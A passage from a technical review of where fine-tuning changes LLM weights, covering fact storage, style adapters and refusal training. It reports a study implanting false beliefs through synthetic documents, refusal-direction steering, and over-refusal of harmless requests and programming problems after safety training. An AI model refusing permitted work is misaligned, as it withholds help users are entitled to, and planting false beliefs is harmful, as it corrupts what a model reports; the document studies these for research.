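Here the model learned a great deal from attention-only training. A model can learn a skill such as counting by drawing on abilities it already has, which it can't do for an arbitrary fact. This might also explain why training only the gate and up projections worked nearly as well here as training the whole MLP, although Kaplan's model learned only a quarter of the new facts that way.

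Zhu and colleagues trace much of the forgetting to a bias in the model's output. They trained the model to count, asked it to caption ordinary pictures, and tracked the probability it gave to number words. This probability hardly changed after attention-only training but rose sharply after MLP training, when the model wrote captions such as "There are 2 photos in the photo". Across methods and stages of training, the bias toward numbers had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the drop in performance on other benchmarks. Some of the lost performance returned when the team trained the model on a different skill, so the model can't have lost the underlying knowledge.

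A bias of this kind can't explain the forgetting in Kaplan's experiment, because the held-out questions had the same format as the training data and training on known facts alone did little harm. New facts seem to interfere with similar old ones, while a narrow new skill can make a model answer everything the same way. Attention-only training reduced both kinds of forgetting in these experiments.

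The protection was weaker in LLaVA-NeXT, where attention-only training lowered scores on the other benchmarks by 7.7 points and gate-and-up training lowered them by 8.7, compared with 16.3 for training the whole MLP. In Qwen2.5-VL, attention-only training did not lower those scores, and the model learned almost as much as it did from MLP training (16.1 points compared with 17.7).

### Adapters as a memory for facts

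The studies by Kaplan and Zhu compared components by training their weights directly. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The training data was 1,000 to 20,000 tokens of made-up phone numbers or false claims about real things, such as "Paris is in Italy".

At each rank, the adapters did well up to a certain amount of data, then got sharply worse. Higher ranks raised this limit, in keeping with the Parametric Memory Law, but not in proportion to the increase in rank. Adapters stored the most per parameter at low ranks, around rank 4.

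These limits are far below what the number of parameters would suggest. A set of phone numbers 20,000 tokens long contains well under 100,000 bits of new information, while a rank-2 adapter on all of Llama's matrices should have room for about 10 million bits. Every run had 1,500 steps with eight examples each, so in a dataset 20 times as large, each phone number appeared one twentieth as often. At least part of the apparent limit on storage may therefore come from too little training on each number.

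Back and colleagues then compared placements on Llama, at ranks up to 64. MLP-only adapters beat attention-only ones in every setting they tried. The MLP adapters had about twice as many parameters at equal rank, and the paper shows the gaps only in charts, so it's hard to say how much of the advantage comes from placement. Some adapters placed on only part of the model also trained unreliably at low ranks.

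The comparison of depths is fairer because adapters on the first 16 blocks and on the last 16 are the same size. The early adapters generally retained more information. On the false claims, they occasionally did better than even adapters on all 32 blocks. Early changes may be more useful because more of the later layers can use the new information.

*Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) also found that adapters work better on MLPs than on attention layers. It tested adapters that store a document's contents, scoring answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with reference answers. Attention-only adapters scored 0.02 to 0.09 lower than MLP-only ones. That gap is substantial, since MLP-only adapters scored just 0.207 on questions about stories and 0.231 on questions about medical records when the model couldn't see the text. Adapters on both kinds of layer scored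 about the same as MLP-only ones (0.208 and 0.221), so more parameters alone don't explain the MLP-only advantage over attention.

The form of the training data can matter as much as the adapter. Back and colleagues trained adapters on the introductions of 15 recent research papers, then had GPT-4.1 grade answers to 450 questions on a scale from 0 to 10. Llama scored 3.2 after training on the original text, 5.9 after training on 40 questions and answers generated from each introduction, and 6.8 after training on a mixture that also included summaries and rewrites. Questions and answers had an advantage because they matched the test format, but summaries and rewrites on their own also beat the original text.

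Training an adapter on a text helps a model answer questions about it, but much less than putting the text in the prompt does. On QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, Llama-3.1-8B answered 32% correctly without the passage, 42% with an adapter trained on it, and 70% with the passage in the prompt.

Dividing the facts among several small adapters can help. Eight rank-4 adapters did better on phone numbers than one rank-32 adapter of the same total size, as long as the system always used the right adapter. When the system had to choose an adapter by comparing a question with the stored research papers, it did no better than a single adapter and sometimes did worse.

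### Reciting a fact and believing it

Most of these experiments ask a model for a fact directly, but a model might answer correctly without using the fact anywhere else. *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) allows a precise test of this because it uses small models, with 31 million weights, trained entirely on artificial facts. In one version, the facts came in groups equivalent to "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". When the researchers changed the fact about where Mary works, the model gave the new employer but almost never changed its answer about where she lives.

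The model may never have learned the connection, though. It could store facts about only 80,000 subjects in this version, compared with 120,000 when the facts were unrelated. That suggests it memorized people's homes separately instead of inferring them from their employers. In another version, two attributes always had matching values. ROME edits to one of them always succeeded, and the other changed to match 90% of the time.

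In larger models, an adapter can do much better. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, proposed three tests for whether a model believes something in a practical sense:

- It uses the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven after learning a false baking temperature.
- It maintains the claim when someone challenges it or asks it to reason from first principles.
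- Its internal activations for the claim resemble those for things it already takes to be true.

They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, another model generated 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true. They then trained a rank-64 adapter on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried persuasive prompts and AlphaEdit, a more recent fact-editing method that, like ROME, changes weights directly.

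After training on the documents, the model usually passed all three tests. One version told users to bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), applied this in other tasks and defended it in a debate with another model. When given a claim in a prompt instead, the model used it but did not defend it under pressure. AlphaEdit did poorly on all three tests, often changing one consequence of a claim but not others. The methods are hard to compare directly because the adapter was trained on about 20 million tokens of supporting text, while AlphaEdit was given a list of short statements.

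The adapter didn't succeed with every claim. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The researchers also trained classifiers on the activations of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. The classifiers caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented news from after the model's training data ended. Detecting a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, since training on the artificial documents could leave other traces in the activations.

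The variety of the documents mattered most for the deeper tests. With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, a model trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as one trained on varied documents, but it was much less likely to apply the claim in other contexts. A high score on direct recall, like those in the placement studies, is therefore weak evidence that a model has absorbed a fact well enough to apply it elsewhere.

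The adapter's rank mainly affected how much training it needed. A rank-1 adapter did much worse than a rank-64 one after a single pass through the documents, but after ten passes the rank-1 adapter also implanted strong beliefs.

### Can attention layers store facts, or are they just slow?

In principle, attention layers can store facts in much the same way as ROME does. When a head attends to a subject's token, V and O together apply a linear map to that token's vector, so updating either matrix can attach a new answer to the subject. An attention adapter can also use the frozen MLPs in later layers, which carried more than half of the effect that Zuo and colleagues measured. A possible disadvantage is that V and O have no layer of neurons between them. An MLP can use its neurons to tell similar subjects apart, but a linear map can only use differences already present in the subjects' vectors.

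Iofinova and Alistarh found that, in their model of unrelated facts, changing only the attention matrices in one of the six blocks was enough to rewrite one or ten facts without harming the rest. Among adapters that made the same edits equally well, attention-only ones tended to preserve the other facts better than MLP-only ones. But adapters on the MLPs or on all layers worked best for a much larger edit, which gave every subject the same answer for one attribute.

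These conditions were favorable because there were only ten new facts, not 8,000, and the training data repeated each one 250 times. But the researchers also chose the best learning rate for each experiment, which Kaplan and colleagues did not do for attention-only training. A better rate might have helped attention in Kaplan's experiment too. It may not have closed the gap, though, because MLP adapters still learned more than attention adapters in the general placement studies that tuned the learning rate for each.

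Still, the evidence fits slow learning better than an inability to store facts. Attention layers can rewrite facts in a tiny model, and they apparently absorbed enough facts in the 7- and 8-billion-weight models to cause forgetting. The rank-1 adapter recovered after ten passes, so a limit on speed can look like a limit on storage when training stops early, although that experiment varied rank and not placement.

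Attention-only training is a reasonable way to teach a model a format while it picks up few facts from the examples. It shouldn't serve as a safeguard against the model learning something, because a larger model, a higher learning rate or more repetition might be enough for it to learn the facts. Settling the question would require training attention-only and MLP-only adapters of equal size on thousands of facts, tuning the learning rate for each, and continuing until neither improves.

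## Which parts must change to alter a model's style?

No single part of a model seems to control its style. Adapters on the attention layers alone can make a model write like a particular author, and another system does this by changing the MLP layers and the inputs to attention. None of the author-imitation studies compared attention-only with MLP-only adapters, so we don't know which would work better.

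### Three things called style

Papers use the word "style" for answer format, tone and an individual author's voice, which need different tests.

Answer format is the shape of a response, such as a single number or a numbered list, and a program can often check it exactly. Deng trained adapters to predict how many stars a user would give a product, and 20.5% of the answers were not a bare number from 1 to 5. Some had the form "4/5", and about 8% of all answers were more review text in the user's style. Learning to write like a reviewer had made these adapters less reliable at following the required format. The format errors disappeared when Deng used rank 8 instead of 128.

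Tone, or register, includes formality, warmth, and the style of a genre such as news. Researchers usually score it with a classifier or a judge model.

An author's voice distinguishes one writer from others in the same genre, and it is the hardest of the three to score. One measure is the probability the model assigns to the author's own text. Another is how often a classifier attributes the model's writing to that author. A third uses a style embedding, a vector from a model trained to tell authors apart, to measure how far a rewritten text has moved toward the target author.

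These automatic scores may not match what readers notice. In *AuthorMix* (Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three people judged each of 250 rewritten sentences. Their ratings of style barely correlated with the embedding score (0.10), while their ratings of meaning correlated better with the automatic measure of meaning (0.47). The raters also agreed with one another much less about style than about meaning.

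Deng compared 30 pairs of story continuations and preferred the adapter's text to the retrieval system's in 23 of the 29 pairs with a clear choice. When Sonnet 4.6 judged the same pairs, it split evenly between the two systems and agreed with Deng about as often as chance would predict.

### Attention adapters for individual users

Deng's main style experiment used stories by 50 authors from WritingPrompts, an online fiction forum. Each author got a rank-64 adapter on Q, K, V and O, trained for three passes over up to 50 stories. Deng then measured the probability that the model gave to the last 100 characters of five other stories by the same author. On Qwen3-4B, this is how much each method improved on the model with no history:

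| Method | Gain (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Retrieving five relevant passages | 0.060 |
| Putting the author's full history in the prompt | 0.076 |
| Attention-only adapter | 0.473 |

The adapter beat retrieval for all 50 authors, so attention-only training made the model better at predicting their writing. The gain may not come entirely from individual voice, though, because the authors share a genre. An adapter that learned only how WritingPrompts stories usually sound would also have improved on the original model. Scoring each author's text with another author's adapter would separate the two effects, but Deng's comparison did not include this test.

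On Llama-3.1-8B, the adapters' advantage over retrieval fell to 0.003 nats per token, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero (−0.016 to 0.021). Their gain over the model with no history was 0.041. Deng suggests that Llama's heavier post-training makes it harder for an adapter to change its writing, but notes that Llama was already better at predicting the stories and that the training settings came from Qwen. All the runs used one learning rate, so a better one might have restored some of the gain.

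For the tests on facts about users, Deng trained separate rank-128 adapters for 20 passes on roughly 12 questions and answers about an invented person. The adapters scored 8.7% on questions about things absent from the person's history, compared with 99.0% for retrieval.

Part of this gap came from the prompt, which told only the retrieval system to say "no" when it found nothing relevant. With a similar instruction, the adapters reached 53.3%. Their training data also had no examples of when to say "no", because every question in it had an answer.

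Retrieval's score is less impressive than it looks, because a system that always answered "no" would score 100% on this test. When the history contained a fact, retrieval gave it only 35.3% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the adapters without the extra instruction.

### Removing the query updates from the later layers

To find out which weights were responsible, Deng removed the adapters' updates to Q in layers 21 to 35, the last 15 of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers. Two control tests removed other updates instead. The table shows the change in percentage points for the adapters with the extra instruction:

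| Updates removed | Absent facts | Present facts |
|---|---|---|
| Q, layers 21–35 | +33.0 | −19.7 |
| Q, layers 5–19 | −3.0 | +2.0 |
| V, layers 21–35 | +18.7 | −12.0 |

The later query updates helped the model recall facts but also made it invent them. Removing these updates reduced both, which is what we would expect if removing part of the adapter simply made the model say "no" more often. The effect depends on depth, since removing the earlier query updates did almost nothing. It isn't specific to query updates, though, because removing the value updates had more than half the effect.

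Deng concludes that the same query weights also cause the style gain. This test can't show that, because it used the adapters trained on facts and didn't measure style.

Deng chose these weights because their updates were among the largest. In both Qwen and Llama, the average update to Q was twice as large as the average update to K, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Deng takes this as a sign that the two models share a mechanism. But Q has four times as many entries as K in both models. If training changes every entry by about the same amount, the update to Q will be √4 = 2 times as large, so matrix size alone could explain the ratio. The largest update to Q in Qwen was only 18% above the average for Q.

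Deng also lists attention as dominating the MLPs in both models. That is true by construction, because the MLP matrices had no adapters.

### Taking content out of a style adapter

An adapter trained on Jack London's novels will learn about sled dogs as well as sentence rhythm. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, tried to separate the two. Their method, EDITORS, has three steps:

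1. GPT-4o mini rewrites each passage as plain factual statements, and a "content adapter" learns to predict these statements.
2. A singular value decomposition of each of the content adapter's updates gives the input directions to which it responds most strongly. The method keeps the first k of them as the columns of a matrix V.
3. A new adapter learns from the original passages, with those directions removed from its input.

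For an input x, the adapted matrix then computes

h = (W + ΔW)(x − VVᵀx)

where W is the frozen matrix and ΔW is the style adapter's update. For example, if x = (2, 1) and the only content direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), then v·x = 2, and subtracting 2v leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. The frozen matrix also loses this part of its input, and the removal stays in place when the model is in use. Wang and colleagues did this only at Q, K and V, with rank-8 style adapters, so O and the MLPs still received the content.

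They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on books by 30 authors, then asked it to write in each author's style about the same seven simple plots, such as a stranded group trying to survive. Six classifiers guessed the author of each passage, and two judge models scored how well it followed the plot. They also measured each passage's word overlap with the author's training text (BLEU), where a high score suggests copying.

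| Method | Attributed to the right author | Followed the plot (0–100) | Overlap with training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 10.8% | 99.9 | 16.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.3% | 59.6 | 47.2 |
| EDITORS | 55.1% | 68.2 | 27.4 |
| EDITORS, starting from an ordinary adapter | 54.1% | 39.2 | 45.6 |

Chance would be about 3%, so attention-only adapters can give Llama-3.1-8B a recognizable author's voice. Deng's weak result on the same model therefore probably doesn't mean that attention adapters can't change its style. Wang and colleagues used far more text than Deng, with 400 passages of about 700 words per author, and trained for eight passes instead of three.

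The last two rows also suggest that much of what an ordinary adapter learns from an author isn't needed to imitate their voice. Starting from an ordinary adapter hardly changed how often the classifiers recognized the author, but it greatly increased copying and made the model worse at following the plot.

Increasing k from 4 to 16 raised the plot score from 54.7 to 69.5 and reduced overlap from 29.4 to 25.1, with only modest changes in style. At k = 16, the method removed 16 of the 4,096 input directions at each matrix, including every direction the content adapter used, so style must be learnable from the rest. Style and content may still share directions normally, since an adapter might use the content directions for style when they are available. The team doesn't report removing 16 random directions, which would have been a useful control.

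The separation of style from content is incomplete. A classifier still identified the author from the plain factual statements 27.2% of the time for the books and 52.8% of the time for news articles by 50 journalists. Some of the original wording may have survived in the statements, but authors also write about different subjects. The classifiers used to score style can therefore score text higher for matching an author's subject matter as well as their voice. Using the same plots for every author reduces this problem.

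Wang and colleagues also used EDITORS to identify authors, which tests whether a model can recognize style rather than produce it. For this task, they normally started from an ordinary adapter:

| Test texts | Ordinary adapter | EDITORS, starting from zero | EDITORS, starting from an ordinary adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, 50 authors | 67.3% | 66.8% | 80.4% |
| Blogs, 50 authors | 65.3% | 62.1% | 83.8% |
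| Books, 30 authors | 75.7% | 73.3% | 82.3% |

Removing the content directions helped only when the adapter had first learned from the full input. Content apparently helps in recognizing these authors, so making the model ignore content can't by itself explain the large gains in the last column.

Removing the content directions from the whole input worked better than blocking only the adapter from using them while the frozen matrix still received them. A style adapter can apparently pick up content indirectly, through the frozen weights around it.

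### Which layers carry an author's voice?

*AuthorMix* provides some evidence about depth. Thillainathan and colleagues trained one adapter for each of ten authors, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to turn neutral paraphrases back into the author's original text. To imitate a new author from just 16 short texts, they combined the adapters of the most similar authors:

ΔW = Σᵢ Mᵢⱼ BᵢAᵢ

Here BᵢAᵢ is author i's update to a matrix in layer j, and Mᵢⱼ is the weight of that author's adapter in that layer. With four adapters and 32 layers, reinforcement learning set only 128 values of Mᵢⱼ. The reward was the geometric mean of two scores, one for movement toward the target author's style and one for keeping the original meaning.

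Giving each adapter a separate weight for each layer produced an average score of 0.34, compared with 0.29 when each adapter had one weight for the whole model. Separate weights also scored higher on measures of style and meaning that were not used in training (0.50 compared with 0.45). So the best mixture of authors seems to vary with depth.

On average, the learned weights were most positive in layers 14 to 21 and mostly negative in layers 24 to 31. Thillainathan and colleagues conclude that the middle layers hold most of the important information about style. The negative weights make this hard to accept without a further test. A negative weight applies an adapter's update in reverse rather than switching it off, which could push the text away from habits that the other authors have and the target author doesn't. The late layers may therefore contribute a lot to style. The weights also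 varied widely between target authors, and the team did not try adapting the middle layers alone.

When the team allowed only weights of zero or more, the score fell to 0.01. But a single adapter at full strength scored about 0.17, and the restricted weights could reproduce it exactly by giving that adapter a weight of one and the others zero. The drop must therefore be mostly a failure of training, which missed a much better available solution. The team instead takes the drop as evidence that the model needs to suppress some adapters.

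### Writing style through the MLPs

AuthorMix's weights apply to a whole layer at a time, so they can't separate attention from the MLPs. *HyperStyler* (Shin, Jeon et al., 2026) targets the MLPs more directly. It uses T5-large, an older type of model with an encoder that reads the source text and a decoder that writes the new version. A second network, a hypernetwork, generates new decoder weights from a style embedding, so the model can adapt to an unfamiliar author without a training run.

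The generated weights form a rank-32 branch beside each of the decoder's MLPs:

output = MLP(x) + σ(x W_down) W_up

Unlike LoRA, this branch has a nonlinear function σ between its two matrices. Shin and colleagues chose the MLPs because earlier work found that they store a lot of linguistic information, which could help with word choice and sentence structure. The hypernetwork also generates five extra key and value vectors for each layer where the decoder attends to the source text. The decoder can then attend to these vectors as well, while the attention projections stay unchanged.

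HyperStyler outperformed TinyStyler, an earlier system that Shin and colleagues retrained on the same base model. Its combined score for style and meaning was 0.418 to TinyStyler's 0.399 on Reddit posts, 0.489 to 0.434 on blogs, and 0.370 to 0.278 on news.

This is only weak evidence that the MLPs are the place to change style. The two systems also choose the target style differently, since TinyStyler averages an author's examples while HyperStyler gives more weight to those that suit the source text. Shin and colleagues also changed the MLPs and the attention inputs together in this comparison, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

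### Does style have a preferred location?

The evidence suggests that training almost any part of the network can change a model's answer format. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment on facts, training any group of weights, even the Q matrices alone, was enough to teach the question-and-answer format. Answer format is also the closest sense of "style" to the one meant in the claim that alignment training mostly teaches style.

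The evidence on tone is indirect, because none of the experiments here trained attention and the MLPs separately on a change of tone. If a constant steering vector is enough to produce a consistent tone, an adapter on V, O or the down matrix could probably do the same, and in many layers.

Reproducing an author's voice may take more than making the same change for every input, because writers adapt their style to their subject. The EDITORS results show that attention-only adapters can still capture much of that voice. There is no comparable result for MLP-only adapters, so there is no good reason yet to think that attention is the better place to adapt voice. The evidence for the middle layers is also too indirect to justify restricting an adapter to them.

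Attention-only adapters are a sensible first choice for changing a model's style and little else. Training only the attention layers on the Alpaca instructions improved the model's answers without the loss of knowledge that came from training the whole model. This is evidence only about side effects, though, and MLP adapters might imitate an author better.

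## Where in the weights does refusal training act?

Refusal training seems to act mainly through the MLP layers. Attention layers help a model recognize harmful requests, but they can largely do this before any safety training. Researchers have used rank-1 adapters on the MLPs alone to teach reasoning models to refuse. They did not test adapters on attention alone, so those might work too.

### One direction or several?

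The best-known result on refusal concerns a model's activations, not its weights. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues subtracted the average residual stream vector for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones:

r = mean(x | harmful) − mean(x | harmless)

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports that one direction in the residual stream strongly influenced refusals in each chat model tested. Adding this direction to the residual stream made the models refuse even harmless requests. A rank-1 adapter can shift the activations for all harmful requests along one direction, so in principle it could be enough to teach a model to refuse.

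Later studies found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified cones of directions, with up to five dimensions, in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Each of a cone's basis vectors strengthens refusal on its own, and so does any combination of them with positive coefficients.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Some of this difference may come from the topics of the prompts. Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, for harmful and harmless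 requests alike. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information.

We can't tell from a direction in the residual stream which weights produce it, since any O or down matrix can write to it. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues examined the weights themselves. According to Zong and colleagues, this study found that the regions critical to safety make up only about 3% of parameters and 2.5% of ranks. The weights important for safety and those important for general usefulness also overlapped less in the MLP layers than in attention.

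In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 2.5% of the ranks is about 100 directions. The weights a trained model uses to refuse may therefore span far more directions than an adapter needs to add refusals.

### Copying refusals into another model

The most direct comparison of attention and MLP weights is the transplant study that Zong and colleagues published in August 2026. They counted how many refusals came along when they copied safety-trained weights into a matching model, using two pairs:

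- RealSafe-R1-7B is a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 28 layers. Its developers trained it on about 10,000 plainly harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.
- saferlhf_ultra_sft is a safety-trained model with 32 layers, which the team paired with Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers kept only harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered, up to 30 from each benchmark. Copying nothing should therefore restore about 0 refusals out of 30, and copying everything should restore about 30. They selected harmless prompts in the same way to measure over-refusal. These were the results when they copied all the weights of one kind, or all the attention and MLP weights in half of the layers:

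| Pair and copied weights | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench | Over-refusals on TwinPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe, attention | 5 | 2 | 10 | 0 of 30 |
| RealSafe, MLPs | 19 | 17 | 27 | 11 of 30 |
| RealSafe, first half | 8 | 11 | 10 | 1 of 30 |
| RealSafe, second half | 9 | 11 | 18 | 1 of 30 |
| Llama, attention | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| Llama, MLPs | 21 | 4 | 17 | 0 of 5 |
| Llama, first half | 18 | 2 | 10 | 0 of 5 |
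| Llama, second half | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 of 5 |

The MLPs restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention in every comparison. In a repeat of the test on the RealSafe pair with 100 new harmful prompts, the MLPs restored 61 refusals and attention restored 8, a gap too large to be due to chance.

Copying the MLPs also transferred over-refusal. In the larger test, the safety-trained model had wrongly refused all 100 prompts. Copying its MLPs transferred 33 of those refusals, while copying its attention transferred 2. The 33 is therefore the share of the safety-trained model's mistakes that carried over, not the rate at which the new model refuses harmless requests in general.

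Only five harmless prompts from TwinPrompt were suitable for the Llama pair, so the zeros in the table are weak evidence. On SGXSTest, copying all the MLPs in this pair restored 4 of 30 correct refusals and 3 of 18 mistaken ones, so the transfer was no more selective than in the other pair.

### How much of the MLPs' lead is size?

Going by the model's published dimensions, the MLPs in the RealSafe pair have about seven times as many weights as the attention layers. Zong and colleagues also copied the MLPs in blocks of four layers, which allows a fairer comparison because one block has almost exactly as many weights as all 28 attention layers together.

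| Copied weights in the RealSafe pair | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench | Larger test (100 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention layers | 5 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Four MLP layers, average over blocks | 3.6 | 2.4 | 6.7 | about 8 |
| Four MLP layers, best block | 7 | 3 | 10 | 13 |

Per weight, the attention layers restored about as many refusals as an average MLP block. In the Llama pair, the attention layers have about as many weights as two MLP blocks. They restored 5, 0 and 0 refusals on the three benchmarks, while the two selected MLP blocks restored 4, 1 and 2.

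This comparison suggests that the MLPs hold most of the transferable refusal behavior largely because they hold most of the weights. It's imperfect, because the attention weights are spread over the whole network while each MLP block covers only a few neighboring layers. The MLPs' larger size doesn't affect the finding about where refusal training left its changes, but it matters when choosing where to put a small adapter, because the study doesn't show that an MLP weight is more useful than an attention weight.

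The Llama pair has another confound. Zong and colleagues describe saferlhf_ultra_sft as a fine-tuned version of the instruct variant of Llama-3.1-8B. If the other model in the pair is the plain pretrained version, as its name suggests, the copied weights include changes from instruction tuning as well as safety training. Some of the restored refusals might then come from instruction tuning, which teaches the model to act as an assistant.

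### Are layers 8 to 11 special?

To find the most important MLP layers, the team started with one block of four layers and kept adding whichever block restored the most refusals. They ran this search for each pair on each of the three harmful benchmarks, and all six searches selected layers 8 to 11 first.

The searches agreed on layers 8 to 11, but the margins were small. In the RealSafe pair, these layers restored 7 refusals on TwinPrompt, compared with 6 for the next best block, and 10 on AdvBench, compared with 9. On SGXSTest, they tied with four other blocks at 3. In the Llama pair, they restored only 2, 0 and 1 refusals. A tie-breaker, the number of safe answers that weren't refusals, decided two of the six searches. In the larger test on the RealSafe pair, layers 8 to 11 again restored the most refusals, with 13 compared with 11 for layers 20 to 23.

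Most of the refusals also depended on layers other than 8 to 11. Copying the second half of the RealSafe model's layers, which doesn't include layers 8 to 11, restored 44 of 100 refusals, while copying the first half restored 24. In the Llama pair, nearly all the benefit came from the first half. Layers 8 to 11 may therefore be the best single block to copy and still not account for most of the behavior.

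The effects of the blocks were not additive. In five of the six searches, the number of refusals fell at some point as the team copied more blocks. On TwinPrompt, copying six RealSafe blocks restored 24 refusals, and copying all seven restored 19. Zong and colleagues conclude that a well-chosen subset can work better than the full set.

Random variation may account for some of these drops. The team also tested each order of adding blocks on the harmless prompts of OR-Bench. Every order ends with the same model, containing all seven RealSafe blocks, yet the three final results were 3, 3 and 6 over-refusals out of 30. Sampling the answers again can evidently change the count by three, so a fall from 18 to 17, or from 64 to 61 in the larger test, is hard to interpret.

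The Llama pair provides stronger evidence that the blocks interact. On TwinPrompt, the eight MLP blocks restored 3 refusals in total when copied one at a time, but 21 when copied together. On AdvBench, the figures were 1 and 17. This could be a threshold effect, in which each block pushes the model only part of the way toward refusing and it takes several together to change the answer.

### Teaching refusals with a rank-1 adapter

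Copying weights shows where a finished change is, but not where a new adapter would work best. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) trained adapters to add refusals to three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights. The training data paired harmful requests with a one-sentence thought ("I should not answer this question!") and a refusal.

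Training all the weights on these examples made the models safer but worse at mathematics, science and programming, a loss other researchers call the "safety tax". Training adapters instead made the models about as safe and kept their reasoning scores close to the original, although the 14-billion-weight model still got a little worse at programming.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then varied the adapter on the 14-billion-weight model, which has 48 layers. They tested ten checkpoints of each version for safety and reasoning, and compared the checkpoints with the best combinations of the two:

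- Rank 1 gave the best results on AIME, a mathematics competition, and was at or near the best on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.
- Adapters on the MLPs alone did about as well as adapters on the MLPs and attention together.
- Within the MLPs, the up projection alone matched all three matrices and beat them on programming. The gate or down projection alone did worse.
- Among groups of 16 layers, layers 17 to 32 did better than layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40. They matched adapters on all layers in mathematics and science and fell slightly behind in programming.

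A rank-1 adapter on the up projection in 16 layers has about 300,000 parameters, based on the model's published dimensions. The researchers compared the versions in charts and picked the checkpoints by their test scores. AIME also has only 30 problems a year, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

The study includes no training runs with attention-only adapters and leaves experiments on attention to future work. It shows that adding attention adapters to MLP adapters brings little benefit, but it does not show that attention-only adapters would fail.

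The advantage of the up projection is a little surprising, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman don't explain it. If refusing only requires pushing the residual stream in one direction, a rank-1 adapter on the down projection should be ideal, while one on the up projection is limited to the directions that existing neurons already write. Perhaps that restriction helps preserve other abilities. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that models that process images forgot far less when their down projections stayed frozen.

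Their result on depth matches the transplant study only loosely. Both papers call their layers "middle", but the ranges barely overlap. Layers 17 to 32 of 48 are about 35% to 67% of the way through the network, while layers 8 to 11 in the two transplanted models are about 25% to 40% of the way through.

### Why might full fine-tuning cost more?

Xue and Mirzasoleiman attribute the lost reasoning ability to changes in too many directions. They measured this with the stable rank, which is

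Σᵢ σᵢ² / σ₁²

where the σᵢ are the singular values of a weight change and σ₁ is the largest. Four equally strong directions give a stable rank of 4, while strengths of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give only 1.03. In most layers, full fine-tuning made changes with a stable rank of about 40 to 100. A rank-1 adapter always has a stable rank of 1.

To explain why extra directions do harm, the researchers analyzed a simple model in which one matrix W performs both an old task and a new one. The tasks depend on different, perpendicular parts of the input. The loss on the new task is

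L(W) = s² ‖P(W − Θ)‖² + σ² ‖(I − P)W‖²

where P selects the part of the input that matters to the new task, Θ is the correct matrix for that task, s² is the strength of the useful signal, and σ² is the much smaller strength of everything else. The first term is the error on the new task. The second penalizes any response to the rest of the input, which is just noise as far as the new task is concerned. But the old task relies on that part of the input.

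Full fine-tuning can reduce both terms to zero, and in doing so it erases the old ability completely. LoRA has a limited rank and uses it first on the larger term, to learn the new task. If any rank is left over, training uses it to reduce the second term by erasing the strongest directions of the old ability. Apart from a remainder that vanishes as the noise gets weaker, the damage is at most

C × (r − r_new) / d_old

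where C is the loss of a model without the old ability, r is the adapter's rank, r_new is the rank the new task needs, and d_old is the stable rank of the old task's matrix. Suppose refusals need rank 1 and the adapter has rank 5. If the old ability uses 100 equally strong directions, the four spare ranks erase 4% of it. If it uses only four, they erase all of it.

The theory therefore favors LoRA when the new behavior is simple and the old ability is complex. Refusal and reasoning plausibly fit that description, but the researchers did not measure the complexity of either. The theory also assumes that training continues until the loss can't fall further, while real training usually stops long before it has erased everything irrelevant to the new task.

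One simpler explanation for at least part of the safety tax is the learning rate. Both methods used the same rate, but the best rate for LoRA is usually about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so the shared rate may have been too high for full fine-tuning.

The other is over-refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that their fully fine-tuned model often refused to answer programming problems unless the prompt forced it to start writing code. A model gets no credit for a problem it refuses, even if it could still solve it. The training data contained only refusals, so nothing in it taught the model when to answer.

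### Does the advantage disappear in ordinary chat models?

The theory predicts that LoRA should do worse when the old ability is simpler. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, using three language-understanding tests. LoRA no longer combined safety and usefulness well. They suggest that following instructions is less complex than reasoning, so the adapter's spare rank does more harm.

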